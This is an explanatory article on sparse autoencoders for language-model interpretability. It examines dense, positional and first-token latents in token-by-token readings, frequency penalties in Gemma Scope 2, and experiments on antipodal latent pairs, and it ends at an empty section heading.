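# Dense, positional and first-token latents in token-by-token readings of sparse autoencoders

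## What does a token-by-token reading of a sparse autoencoder show?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model. Each activation is a long vector of numbers, and a person can usually learn nothing from reading them one by one. The SAE rewrites the vector as a short list of active entries from a much larger dictionary, and many of these entries have a recognisable theme. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, describes one entry for Arabic script and another for DNA sequences in a small model. The researchers also published a page that lists every entry active on each token of 25 texts.

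In a token-by-token reading, someone runs a text through the model and its sparse autoencoder (SAE) and lists which latents fire on each token. They hope the list reflects what the model represents about that text. But some latents appear in readings of almost any prompt, because they fire on a large share of all tokens whatever the topic, follow a token's position, or respond to an abnormally large activation at the start of the sequence.

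### From text to a list of latents

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Most language models are transformers, which keep a vector called the residual stream for each token. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Attention copies information from earlier tokens into the vectors of later ones, so in "The ferry left" the vector at "left" can also encode that the previous word was "ferry".

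An SAE for the residual stream takes this vector, $x$, at one chosen layer and passes it through an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The vector $x$ has $n$ entries and $f(x)$ has $M$, where $M$ is far larger than $n$. Each entry of $f(x)$ is a latent. Row $i$ of $W_{enc}$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$. The further $x$ points along this direction, the larger the latent's input to the activation function $\sigma$, which sets most entries of $f(x)$ to zero. The latents that stay above zero are active, or "fire". Column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the decoder direction $d_i$ of latent $i$, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a constant vector plus the sum of $f_i(x)\,d_i$ over the active latents.

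Many papers call these entries "features". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) prefer "latent" in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for Google's SAEs on its Gemma 3 models, and keep "feature" for whatever the model itself represents. The distinction matters here because it is still unclear how well latents match the model's features.

Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small, averaged over a very large number of activations:

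$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows as more latents fire or as they fire more strongly, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. Neither term measures whether a latent makes sense to a human reader. Four versions of the SAE appear throughout the literature, and they differ mainly in $\sigma$ and $S$:

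- ReLU SAEs, the kind that Bricken and colleagues trained, turn negative inputs into zeros and penalise the sum of the activations, which has the side effect of shrinking them.
- Gated SAEs, from Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use one path to decide which latents fire and another to estimate how strongly.
- TopK SAEs, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, developed at OpenAI, keep the $k$ largest latents on each token and drop the rest, with no penalty term.
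- JumpReLU SAEs, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each latent its own learned threshold and penalise the number of active latents directly.

In all four versions an activation is zero or positive, never negative.

The reconstruction is also never perfect, so any reading misses part of the model's state. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of a 16-million-latent SAE, its predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

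### Density and L0

The density of a latent is the fraction of tokens in a reference corpus on which it is active. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, or the average length of the list. The two quantities are tied together. Write $a_{it} = 1$ if latent $i$ fires on token $t$ and $0$ otherwise, and take $N$ tokens. Then

$$L0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{i} a_{it} = \sum_{i}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} a_{it}\Big) = \sum_{i} p_i$$

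where $p_i$ is the density of latent $i$. Counting the active entries token by token gives the same total as counting them latent by latent. L0 is therefore the sum of all the densities, and a latent with density 0.4 takes up, on average, four tenths of a place in every token's list.

A typical latent fires on very few tokens. Many of the SAEs that McDougall and colleagues released have about 16,000 latents and a target L0 of 100, so the average latent fires on roughly 0.6% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a latent dense when its density is above 0.1, meaning that it fires on more than 10% of tokens. In an SAE of that size, a dense latent fires at least sixteen times as often as the average one.

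Dense latents are rare in the dictionary but common in the lists of latents active on each token. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that fewer than 0.06% of the latents in an SAE with 131,000 latents are active on more than 10% of tokens. That is at most about 80 latents, but each adds at least a tenth of an entry to the average token's list. An SAE near that limit would therefore have about eight or more dense latents per list on average. If its L0 were 50, eight entries would be about a sixth of the list.

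Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore recommended, in a 2025 research update, that interpretability scores for an SAE also be averaged with each latent weighted by how often it fires. Researchers usually give every latent equal weight. The team described an extreme case in which this misleads: nearly all the latents encode specific pairs of adjacent tokens, and a small remainder reconstructs everything else. The equal-weight average would be excellent, but anyone who typed in a sentence would repeatedly see the remaining latents fire. Weighting by frequency better reflects what that person sees.

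### An invented reading

The example below uses the sentence "The ferry left Bergen after the storm." The sentence, the five latents and all the numbers are invented. Input to many models should start with a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, so the list has nine tokens. A blank cell means that the latent is inactive on that token.

| Token | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C | Latent D | Latent E |
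|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS token | | | 412.0 | | |
| The | 4.1 | | | | |
| ferry | 3.6 | 0.8 | | 9.2 | |
| left | 4.4 | 1.5 | | 2.7 | |
| Bergen | 3.2 | 2.1 | | 1.9 | |
| after | 4.8 | 2.9 | | | |
| the | 4.5 | 3.4 | | | |
| storm | 3.9 | 4.2 | | | 8.6 |
| . | 2.7 | 4.9 | | | 3.0 |
| *Density in a large corpus* | *0.42* | *0.35* | *0.001* | *0.0006* | *0.0009* |

Latents D and E are the kind a reader hopes to find. D responds to boats and travel by sea. It peaks on "ferry" and stays active for the next two tokens because their vectors still hold some of that information. E responds to bad weather. Latent A is active on every token except the BOS token, and its values have no apparent connection to ferries. B rises steadily from the third token to the full stop, and C has one very large value on the BOS token and is inactive afterwards. D and E account for five of the 21 active entries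 in the table.

How much of this a reader notices depends on the order of the results. People usually do such readings on Neuronpedia, a public website. In June 2026 its front page offered search over 50 million latents and other vectors, by explanation or by running custom text through a model. According to its documentation, Neuronpedia ranks the results of a text search by highest activation by default. In the invented case, this puts C first, with an activation about 45 times that of the next latent. A newer search tool for the site, announced in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025), ranks latents by the number of tokens they fire on, which puts A first and B second. Neither ranking starts with a latent about the ferry or the storm.

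The same tool has a slider that hides latents above a chosen density and a switch that hides the BOS token. Lin explains that some latents fire so often that they add noise, and that values on the BOS token can drown out the other results. The example needs both controls because a density limit of 0.1 removes A and B but leaves C. C fires only on the first token of each 1,024-token context, so its density is about 0.001.

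However, a strict density limit can hide latents that have a clear meaning. In the same post, Lin looked for a latent that fires on words beginning with "z". He had to raise the density limit to find it, because such a general latent fires on more text than a latent for "zebra". It fired on all 427 z-words he took from a Scrabble list.

Real readings are messier than the table. Smith and colleagues remarked that when an arbitrary sentence is typed into Neuronpedia, the latents that activate do not seem to correspond perfectly to crisp explanations. This is an experienced team's impression, not a measurement. Dense latents are only part of the reason, as the team also complains of weak activations that make no sense and of latents that are "warped in weird ways".

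### Is the latent real, and is it about this text?

A reader may suspect that latent A is an artifact of the SAE, but may try to explain latent B by looking for something in the sentence that builds up towards the storm. These reactions raise two different questions: whether a latent reflects anything in the model, and whether its firing carries information about the text.

A latent fails the first question if it is a training artifact, meaning that it exists only because of how the SAE was trained and corresponds to nothing in the model. Bricken and colleagues first raised this possibility before the debate about dense latents, when they were studying latents that rarely fire. Many of their SAEs contained a cluster of latents with extremely low density, which in one run fired on around one token in ten million. Almost none of these latents were interpretable, and the team concluded that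 the cluster "appears to be an artifact of the autoencoder training process".

Even there the verdict was open to argument, because being hard to interpret did not show whether the latents reflected the model or the SAE's training. In a comment published with the paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reported a similar cluster in an SAE he had trained on a different one-layer model. Nearly all the latents in it shared one encoder direction, and the same direction came back when he changed the random seed, which he took as a sign of something true about the model. But when he trained an SAE that could not use that direction, a cluster formed anyway along a new one, which fits better with a cause in the training.

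"Artifact" is also a poor description of some dense latents. Dense latents often come in antipodal pairs, meaning two latents with nearly opposite directions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) attributes these pairs to the constraint that activations cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to encode a quantity that can be positive or negative, one for each sign. The pairs disappear when the activation function permits negative values. The split into two latents is therefore a product of the SAE's design, but the quantity they encode may come from the model itself.

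The second question has a partial answer in arithmetic. Let $T$ be any property that a token's context may have, such as being in Arabic. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(T \mid \text{latent fires}) = \frac{P(\text{latent fires} \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(\text{latent fires})} \le \frac{P(T)}{p}$$

where $p$ is the latent's density. Seeing the latent fire can multiply the probability of $T$ by at most $1/p$, whatever $T$ is. For latent A, with density 0.42, the ceiling is a factor of 2.4. Compare the Arabic latent of Bricken and colleagues. Arabic text made up 0.13% of their training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, so its firing raised the probability of Arabic more than 600-fold. Someone who spots that latent in a list has learned something about the text. Someone who spots A has learned very little, even if A turns out to be a faithful copy of something the model computes.

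The ceiling applies only to the fact that a latent fires. The strength of the firing can carry more information. For example, B's value at "storm" lets a reader estimate how far into the sentence the word is. A low density also doesn't guarantee a useful answer. C's firing could in principle multiply a probability by a thousand, but it shows only that the token is first in the sequence, which the reader already knew.

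Replacing the sentence with "My uncle sold radios in the village.", which has the same number of words, separates B and C from D and E. If B follows only the distance from the start of the sentence, it climbs just as before. C still has its huge value on the BOS token, because none of the new words come before it. D and E no longer activate. B may still be a feature of the model. Sun and colleagues point out that a model has to track how far it is into a sentence to predict the full stop, so a latent like B may well reflect something the model uses all the time. But it would be a mistake to read B's rise across "after the storm" as a growing sense of danger.

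## Why does training allow latents that fire on most tokens?

An SAE is meant to give a short list of active latents for each token. Common training methods control the average length of that list, but not how often any single latent appears on it, so a latent can fire on 42% of all tokens, as latent A in the ferry sentence does. Smith and colleagues made this argument in 2025 and then changed the penalty to see whether the dense latents would disappear. Most of them did, but it is much less clear whether the information they carried disappeared too.

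### A penalty on the average

Since L0 is the sum of all the densities, the average sparsity penalty of a JumpReLU SAE over a training batch is

$$\lambda\,L0 = \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i = \lambda M\bar{p}$$

where $p_i$ is now the density of latent $i$ within the batch and $\bar{p}$ is the mean density of the $M$ latents. Nothing else about the densities enters the formula. If one latent fires more often and others fire less often to compensate, the penalty stays the same.

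Suppose an SAE has 1,000 latents and an L0 of 20. Every latent could have a density of 0.02, or 20 latents could have a density of 0.5 and the other 980 a density of about 0.0102. The penalty is $20\lambda$ in both cases, but the uneven SAE would be much more tiresome to read, because the same 20 latents would supply ten of the twenty entries on an average list. The sum of the squared densities is 0.4 in the even case and about 5.1 in the uneven one.

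The mathematics of a single latent leads to the same conclusion. Write $z_i$ for the input of latent $i$ in a JumpReLU SAE and $\theta_i$ for its learned threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived how the average loss changes with this threshold:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial\theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[\,I_i \mid z_i = \theta_i\,] - \lambda\big)\,\rho_i(\theta_i)$$

$I_i$ measures how much the reconstruction error would grow if the latent stopped firing on a token right at its threshold, and $\rho_i(\theta_i)$ measures how common such tokens are. The threshold settles where the bracket is zero, so a borderline firing reduces the error by $\lambda$ on average. This required reduction is the same for every latent, whether it fires on half of all tokens or on one in a million.

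Smith and colleagues note that a very similar argument applies to TopK SAEs, where the densities always add up to $k$. With $k = 20$, both SAEs in the example are possible. A latent is active on a token whenever its value is among the $k$ largest for that token, no matter how many other tokens it is active on.

This explains why training permits dense latents, but to appear, they must also reduce the reconstruction error. If the model's activations vary along some direction on nearly every token, an SAE that omits that direction makes an error nearly everywhere. An antipodal pair of latents along the direction would correct this error while adding about one entry to each token's list.

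### What the 2024 comparisons found

Researchers had noticed the problem before they had this explanation. In June 2024, Cunningham and Conerly of Anthropic compared TopK and Gated SAEs with standard ReLU SAEs. They presented the results as informal notes, to be read like preliminary experiments at a lab meeting. Their counts were as follows:

| SAE | L0 | Latents above 1% density | Latents above 0.1% density |
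|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 50$ | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, $k = 20$ | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard ReLU | 38 | 13 | 360 |

The TopK SAE with $k = 20$ has nearly seven times as many latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens as the Gated SAE, although its lists are only about half as long. But such comparisons depend heavily on the threshold. Cunningham and Conerly write that both newer types have more dense latents than the standard one, but for the Gated SAE this is true only in the last column.

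They also inspected the densest latents. In a run with $k = 100$, dozens of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens, and these seemed largely uninterpretable. In a run with $k = 20$ and 256,000 latents, the densest ones did not seem pathological. They therefore advised training sparser SAEs rather than abandoning the new methods.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues then found a similar pattern in Google's Gemma 2 9B. They trained three types of SAE, all with 131,000 latents, at three depths of the model. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more latents above 10% density than Gated SAEs, though the number of these latents fell close to zero in the sparsest SAEs. However, Gated SAEs had about as many latents above 1% density as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more when L0 was high.

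Gated SAEs have fewer very dense latents, plausibly because their training penalises the size of the activations (an L1 penalty), as in ReLU SAEs. On average this penalty is $\lambda\sum_i p_i m_i$, where $m_i$ is the mean strength of latent $i$ when it fires. This is also a plain sum over latents, with no term for how unevenly they fire, so the argument about averages can't explain the difference by itself. But L1 penalises strong activations more than weak ones, whereas L0 penalises both equally. A latent that fires strongly on half of all tokens therefore gets a large penalty under L1 and a fairly small one under L0.

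No one seems to have tested this properly. In the comments on the LessWrong post *JumpReLU SAEs + Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, a reader asked whether the high-frequency latents came from the activation function, the L0 penalty or both. A team member guessed that an L1 penalty would get rid of them but said the team had not checked.

### Charging more for frequent latents

If the trouble is that the penalty ignores the spread of the densities, the obvious repair is to add a term that depends on it. Smith and colleagues replaced the L0 penalty with

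$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{\omega_0}\right)$$

and called it the quadratic-frequency penalty. The first part is the ordinary L0 penalty. The second grows with the square of each latent's density, and $\omega_0$ sets the density at which it starts to matter. For a latent far below $\omega_0$ the extra term is negligible, and for one far above it the extra term dominates. Applied to the two SAEs with 1,000 latents, it gives:

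| | All latents at 0.02 | 20 at 0.5, 980 at 0.0102 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 penalty, in units of $\lambda$ | 20 | 20 |
| Quadratic-frequency penalty, $\omega_0 = 0.1$ | 24 | 71 |
| Quadratic-frequency penalty, $\omega_0 = 0.01$ | 60 | 530 |

The slope of $p(1 + p/\omega_0)$ is $1 + 2p/\omega_0$, so a borderline firing of latent $i$ now has to reduce the error by $\lambda(1 + 2p_i/\omega_0)$ instead of $\lambda$. With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, that is $11\lambda$ for a latent at density 0.5 and about $1.2\lambda$ for one at 0.0102. Training therefore raises the thresholds of dense latents until only their more useful firings remain.

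A simpler penalty, $\sum_i p_i^2$ alone, would push all latents towards the same density at a fixed L0, because this sum equals $M$ times the squared mean density plus $M$ times the variance of the densities. Smith and colleagues rejected it because it penalises very rare latents too little and would leave an SAE with few of them. A latent for DNA sequences, for example, should be rare because DNA sequences are rare.

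Measuring each latent separately is also not enough to prevent dense latents. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), which studies a different kind of autoencoder, penalises the density of each latent's activations over a batch without also pushing them to shrink. It uses the Hoyer measure, which is based on the sum of the activations divided by their Euclidean norm. For a latent that always fires with the same strength, this ratio is the square root of the number of tokens on which it fires. Each further firing therefore adds less than the previous one, whereas under the quadratic term it adds more. At a fixed L0, such a penalty would be lower for the uneven SAE in the example than for the even one.

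### The test on Gemma 2

Smith and colleagues tested the quadratic-frequency penalty on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned model Gemma 2 9B IT. They trained SAEs with 131,000 latents from scratch on instruction-tuning data, setting $\omega_0$ to 0.1 or 0.01, and compared them with ordinary JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs.

Reconstruction was slightly worse at a given L0 than with the ordinary JumpReLU penalty, as expected when training no longer optimises for L0 directly, but it still compared favourably with TopK and Gated SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had worried in 2024 that JumpReLU SAEs might owe their better reconstruction partly to their dense latents, and that removing these might push performance back towards that of Gated SAEs. On this layer, at least, JumpReLU SAEs kept most of their advantage.

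As intended, the new penalty also suppressed the high-frequency latents and left the rest of the density histogram largely unchanged, particularly with $\omega_0 = 0.1$.

Whether the latents became easier to interpret depends on how one takes the average. Smith and colleagues scored latents automatically. A language model reads texts on which a latent fires, along with some on which it doesn't, and writes an explanation. It then uses the explanation to estimate how strongly the latent fires on further sequences. The score $s_i$ of latent $i$ is the rank correlation between the estimates and the real values. The uniform and frequency-weighted averages of these scores are:

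$$\text{uniform} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i s_i \qquad\qquad \text{frequency-weighted} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

The uniform and frequency-weighted averages can differ widely. If each dense latent in the uneven SAE with 1,000 latents scores 0.2 and each of the others scores 0.7, the uniform average is 0.69, but the frequency-weighted average is 0.45 because the dense latents account for half of the entries.

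In the experiment, the uniform averages showed no clear pattern, though Gated and TopK SAEs did slightly better and the JumpReLU variants slightly worse. The frequency-weighted averages fell as L0 rose for nearly all SAEs, but for SAEs with the new penalty they started to rise again at high L0. The paper offers no good explanation for this rise and does not investigate it. Gated SAEs had the best scores at low L0.

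The new penalty helped mainly in SAEs with long lists. Rarer latents tended to score better than frequent ones at every level of sparsity. But even the SAEs with the new penalty kept some latents that were both frequent and interpretable, which is a reason not to treat density itself as the fault.

### Gemma Scope 2

Google then used a version of this idea in Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues combined two penalties, whose names are easy to confuse. The main one is a "quadratic L0 penalty", which squares the difference between the length of the list and a target length $L_0^\star$:

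$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\,\big(\lVert f(x)\rVert_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2$$

The squared penalty depends only on how many latents fire on a token, not which ones. If the same few latents fired on every token, the penalty would be no higher than if different ones did. A secondary penalty therefore targets high-frequency latents directly.

The team found that an aggressive version of the secondary penalty could eliminate all latents above 10% density. It measured density in residual-stream SAEs on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, excluding special tokens such as BOS. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the remaining latents that fired more often were still slightly less interpretable.

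The result shows that an SAE can avoid having dense latents, since these SAEs have none by the 0.1 threshold. Their lists of active latents are no shorter, though. An SAE with an L0 of 100 still lists an average of 100 latents per token, and if no latent fires on more than a tenth of tokens, at least 1,000 different latents must appear across those lists.

### Removed, or only split?

Smith and colleagues were unsure whether their penalty was an improvement. They had not tried the new SAEs on practical tasks such as steering a model. They also doubted whether anyone should remove dense latents at all, since some might be meaningful directions that nobody has interpreted yet. They worried that the penalty might just split each dense latent into several that fire less often but are equally uninterpretable, "effectively sweeping the problem under the rug".

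This last worry is serious because such a division lowers the penalty. For example, ten latents could replace one latent with density 0.5, each writing the same decoder direction and firing on a different tenth of the original tokens. Each would have density 0.05, so together they would still add 0.5 to L0, and the reconstruction would be unchanged. With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, however, their total penalty would be $0.75\lambda$ instead of $3\lambda$. The only drawback would be using nine more latents, which is very few in a dictionary of 131,000.

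Splitting could even make the SAE look better. Suppose one of the ten latents fires when the dense signal occurs in code and another when it occurs in French text. An automatic explainer might label them "code" and "French" and receive good scores for both. But both latents would be reconstructing the dense signal, not anything about code or French, and a density limit of 0.1 would no longer hide them from a reader.

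Smith and colleagues mention in a footnote that something similar may already happen in Gated SAEs. The counts from 2024 are consistent with this, since Gated SAEs had fewer latents above 10% density but, at high L0, more above 1%. This evidence is only suggestive, because other mechanisms could produce such a histogram.

A commenter on the post made a related objection, suggesting that the dense latents might be basis directions of a dense subspace, meaning a set of several directions in which the model stores something on most tokens. For comparison, a location on a map needs two coordinates. An SAE could describe it with latitude and longitude or with any other pair of axes, and someone who saw only the values on one tilted axis might find them meaningless. Such latents would fire often and look uninterpretable, and breaking them up would move the SAE further from the model's features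 even if the interpretability scores improved.

The same reader asked why the spread of the densities should matter. The usual sparsity penalty is at least connected to description length, which is how briefly one can write down the activations. The uneven SAE in the example does better by that standard. If latents fire independently, stating which of them are active takes at least $-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits per token for a latent of density $p$. This adds up to about 141 bits when all 1,000 latents have density 0.02, but only about 100 bits in the uneven case. A shorter description is not necessarily a more readable one. One of the authors replied that ad hoc training methods are fine as long as the evaluation measures what people care about. The reader agreed with the principle but doubted that automatic interpretability scores measure that.

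A fairly simple measurement could distinguish splitting from removal. Train one SAE with the ordinary penalty and another with the frequency penalty on the same activations. Take the decoder directions of the dense latents in the ordinary SAE, and let $P$ be the projection onto the subspace that they span. Then calculate, for each SAE,

$$R = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert P(x-\hat{x})\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert P(x-\mu)\rVert^2}$$

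where $\mu$ is the mean activation. $R$ is the share of the variation in the dense subspace that the SAE reconstructs. If $R$ is nearly as high with the frequency penalty as without it, the signal is still in the reconstruction and rarer latents must be carrying it. If $R$ drops sharply, the SAE has stopped representing the signal, which has gone into the reconstruction error. The small loss of overall accuracy on Gemma 2 cannot settle this, because it doesn't show how much of the error lies in the dense subspace.

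If $R$ stays high, the next step is to find the latents responsible. This means collecting, for each dense direction, the rarer latents whose decoder directions lie close to it, and counting the tokens on which at least one fires. If ten latents with density 0.05 cover half of all tokens between them, they are probably pieces of one dense latent.

It is better to compare subspaces than to look for each old latent in the new SAE. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that the subspace of the high-frequency latents is robust to the SAE's random seed, but the individual latents are not. A missing latent might therefore reflect a change of seed and not the penalty. Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the model or from training by removing the dense subspace from the activations before they trained a new SAE.

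## Are dense latents features of the model or products of training?

Some dense latents already looked like mistakes before Sun and colleagues ran this test, because they seemed only to cancel other latents. Gao and colleagues had inspected by hand the densest latents of several SAEs, which differed in size and training but were all for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The ten densest latents often included two whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity close to −1, meaning that they pointed in nearly opposite directions. A latent for the first token and another for repetitive text always seemed to have such an opposite, and the less dense latent of each pair always looked uninterpretable.

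Gao and colleagues conjectured that these pairs were "symptoms of optimization failure". On this account, the denser latent fires on some tokens where it shouldn't, and its opposite fires on the same tokens to cancel the error. Suppose a token has the value 1 along a direction $d$, but the denser latent fires with strength 3. If the opposite latent fires with strength 2, the reconstruction is still correct, because $3d + 2(-d) = d$. A better SAE would use one latent with strength 1, which would make the token's list of active latents one entry shorter.

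They did not test the conjecture, and another of their observations is hard to explain by a failure of training. The two densest latents were the same in every SAE they inspected. One fires more and more towards the end of the context, and the other towards the beginning. An accident of optimisation would be unlikely to produce the same two latents in SAEs of different sizes.

### Why one signed quantity takes two latents

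The ban on negative activations can also explain opposite latents, without any failure being involved. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) describes the case of a single direction. If the model stores a signed quantity $s$ along a unit direction $u$, the SAE needs one latent with decoder direction $u$ and another with $-u$.

The SAE could in principle get around this, because its reconstruction also contains a constant vector. It could set the constant to the lowest value of $s$ and use a single latent to represent how far $s$ is above that value. An invented example shows why training would not normally produce this solution. Suppose $s$ is −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of tokens, respectively.

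| Arrangement | Mean squared error | L0 | Mean sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent along $u$, constant at $0$ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| One latent along $u$, constant at $-2u$ | 0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Two latents along $u$ and $-u$, constant at $0$ | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The pair reconstructs $s$ perfectly, with fewer and weaker activations than the single latent that starts from −2. It has the lowest loss under both an L0 and an L1 penalty, unless the penalty is so heavy that the SAE stops reconstructing negative values. Each latent fires on 30% of tokens, so both count as dense.

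*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* gives a general version of this argument for data that vary along a single line. The optimal dictionary has one latent if the variable is sparse and two opposite latents if it is dense. If so, a perfectly optimised SAE would have such pairs, and they aren't an optimisation failure. The derivation assumes an L1 penalty and an ideal encoder, so it doesn't prove that every pair in a real TopK or JumpReLU SAE arises this way.

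Zhu and colleagues also built an SAE that keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values, so its latents can be negative as well as positive. One latent is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. This shows that one signed latent can represent what would otherwise take two. The experiments covered reconstruction, probing and steering, but did not measure density.

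A token-by-token reading can help distinguish the two explanations of pairs. If one latent cancels the other's errors, both must fire on the same token, whereas latents that represent the two signs of one quantity should fire on different tokens. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that most high-frequency latents have a partner that points in the opposite direction and never fires on the same token, so neither can cancel the other's errors. Gao and colleagues do not report how often their opposite latents fired together, so some of their pairs may still have worked as they conjectured.

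### How common are the pairs?

Sun and colleagues measured this mainly on Gemma Scope, Google's earlier collection of JumpReLU SAEs for its small open model Gemma 2 2B. They gave each latent $i$ an antipodality score:

$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\;\cos\!\big(w_i, w_j\big)\cdot\cos\!\big(d_i, d_j\big)$$

Here $w_i$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$ and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. For each other latent, the formula multiplies the cosine between the two encoder directions by the cosine between the two decoder directions, and it keeps the highest product. If the encoder directions of two latents have a cosine of −0.95 and their decoder directions have a cosine of −0.98, the product is 0.93.

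Including the encoder is important because Gao and colleagues had reported only decoder similarities. A latent that cancels another's errors has to respond to some of the same activations, so the two encoder directions should not be nearly opposite. If the encoder directions were similar and the decoder directions opposed, the product would be negative and the score would not count the two latents as a pair. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues checked and found that the score approaches 1 only when both cosines are close to −1.

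The score rises strongly with density. Most dense latents, particularly those with a density above 0.3, score above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 16 and in TopK SAEs that the team trained on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, so it doesn't depend on one model or activation function.

However, a high score doesn't prove that two latents measure a single quantity, because they could represent two separate features that never occur together. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes an experiment on artificial data in which the features of each pair lie in opposite directions and are never active together. An ordinary SAE with enough latents learned one direction per feature. A signed quantity would give the same geometry, so distinguishing the two cases requires evidence about what the latents respond to.

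Another experiment with artificial data shows that a latent's direction alone can be misleading. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), two true features had almost exactly opposite directions, and the SAE learned only one latent for the line they shared. The latent's direction matched one feature with an absolute cosine of 0.9997, but it fired on none of the samples with that feature and on every sample with the other. The paper attributes the opposite directions to superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions, rather than to a failure of the SAE's training.

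Superposition seems less likely to explain dense pairs. Sharing a line works well for two rare features because they seldom occur together. Two independent features that each occur on 30% of tokens would occur together on 9% of tokens, where the model could recover only the difference between their values. Dense features that share a line would therefore have to be mutually exclusive, like opposite ends of a scale.

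### Removing the subspace and training again

The pairs explain the form that dense latents take, but they don't show where the underlying quantities come from. For that, Sun and colleagues turned to layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, its final layer. They trained TopK SAEs on a billion tokens of web text and identified the dense latents. Let $P$ be the projection onto the subspace that these latents span. The team replaced each activation $x$ with

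$$x' = x - Px$$

and trained a new SAE on the altered activations. As a control, they trained a third SAE after removing the subspace of an equally large set of non-dense latents. They did all this with 16,384 latents and again with 32,768, and measured the densities on 100 million tokens from a different collection of web text.

If SAE training produces dense latents whatever the data, an SAE trained without the dense subspace should find other directions for them. It should have few if dense latents depend on something in the removed subspace. At both sizes, this SAE had far fewer high-density latents than either the original or the control. Sun and colleagues write that "virtually no dense latents" appeared. The workshop abstract stated the same result slightly more strongly, reporting no new ones.

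The old dense latents could not return because their directions were gone, but new ones could still have formed in other directions. Their absence is good evidence that training doesn't create dense latents out of arbitrary activations.

The control deals with the objection that removing any subspace leaves less to reconstruct, which might by itself lower the densities. It matches the number of latents removed, but the two subspaces probably differ in dimension and variance. Dense latents come in pairs, so 100 of them span perhaps 50 dimensions, whereas 100 ordinary latents may span close to 100. The control therefore probably removed more dimensions, which strengthens the result. But dense directions vary on most tokens and ordinary ones on few, so removing the dense subspace probably took away much more of the variance.

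That leaves open the possibility that an SAE puts dense latents along any direction with enough variance. Gao and colleagues had seen an extreme version of this in GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. When they allowed 256 or especially 512 active latents per token, some SAEs learned many dense latents, plausibly because listing the directions of greatest variance had become a competitive way to reconstruct the activations. In *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, Stolfo, Wu and Sachan (2025) also reported that dense latents align with the principal directions of variance.

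Sun and colleagues, who include the same three researchers, are more cautious in the later paper. They found that one antipodal pair consistently reconstructs most of the direction with the greatest variance, but the other dense latents lie mostly outside the top five such directions. Variance alone therefore doesn't predict where dense latents appear. A control that removed the same amount of variance without removing the dense subspace would be a more direct test.

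Sun and colleagues also counted the dense latents during training. The number levelled off within about 100,000 steps and stayed stable. They take this as a further sign that the latents reflect the model and that more training of the same kind would not remove them. This is much weaker evidence than the retraining experiment, since a latent that exists only because the loss function rewards it would also persist as long as the loss function stayed the same.

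The choice of layer also matters, because the number of dense latents rises in the last two layers of Gemma 2 2B, and the subspace they span there differs markedly from the one in the middle layers. A result for layer 25 may well hold for layer 12, but nobody seems to have published the same experiment for other layers or other models. Work from late 2025 and 2026 has mostly dealt with the antipodal pairs and the effects of random seeds.

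Sun and colleagues call dense latents "an intrinsic property of the residual space". This seems to conflict with the Gemma Scope 2 result, because the frequency penalty used there could eliminate dense latents without changing the model's activations. Both results can hold if the model's activations vary within some subspace on most tokens and the training method determines how that subspace is divided among latents.

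### The subspace recurs, but the latents do not

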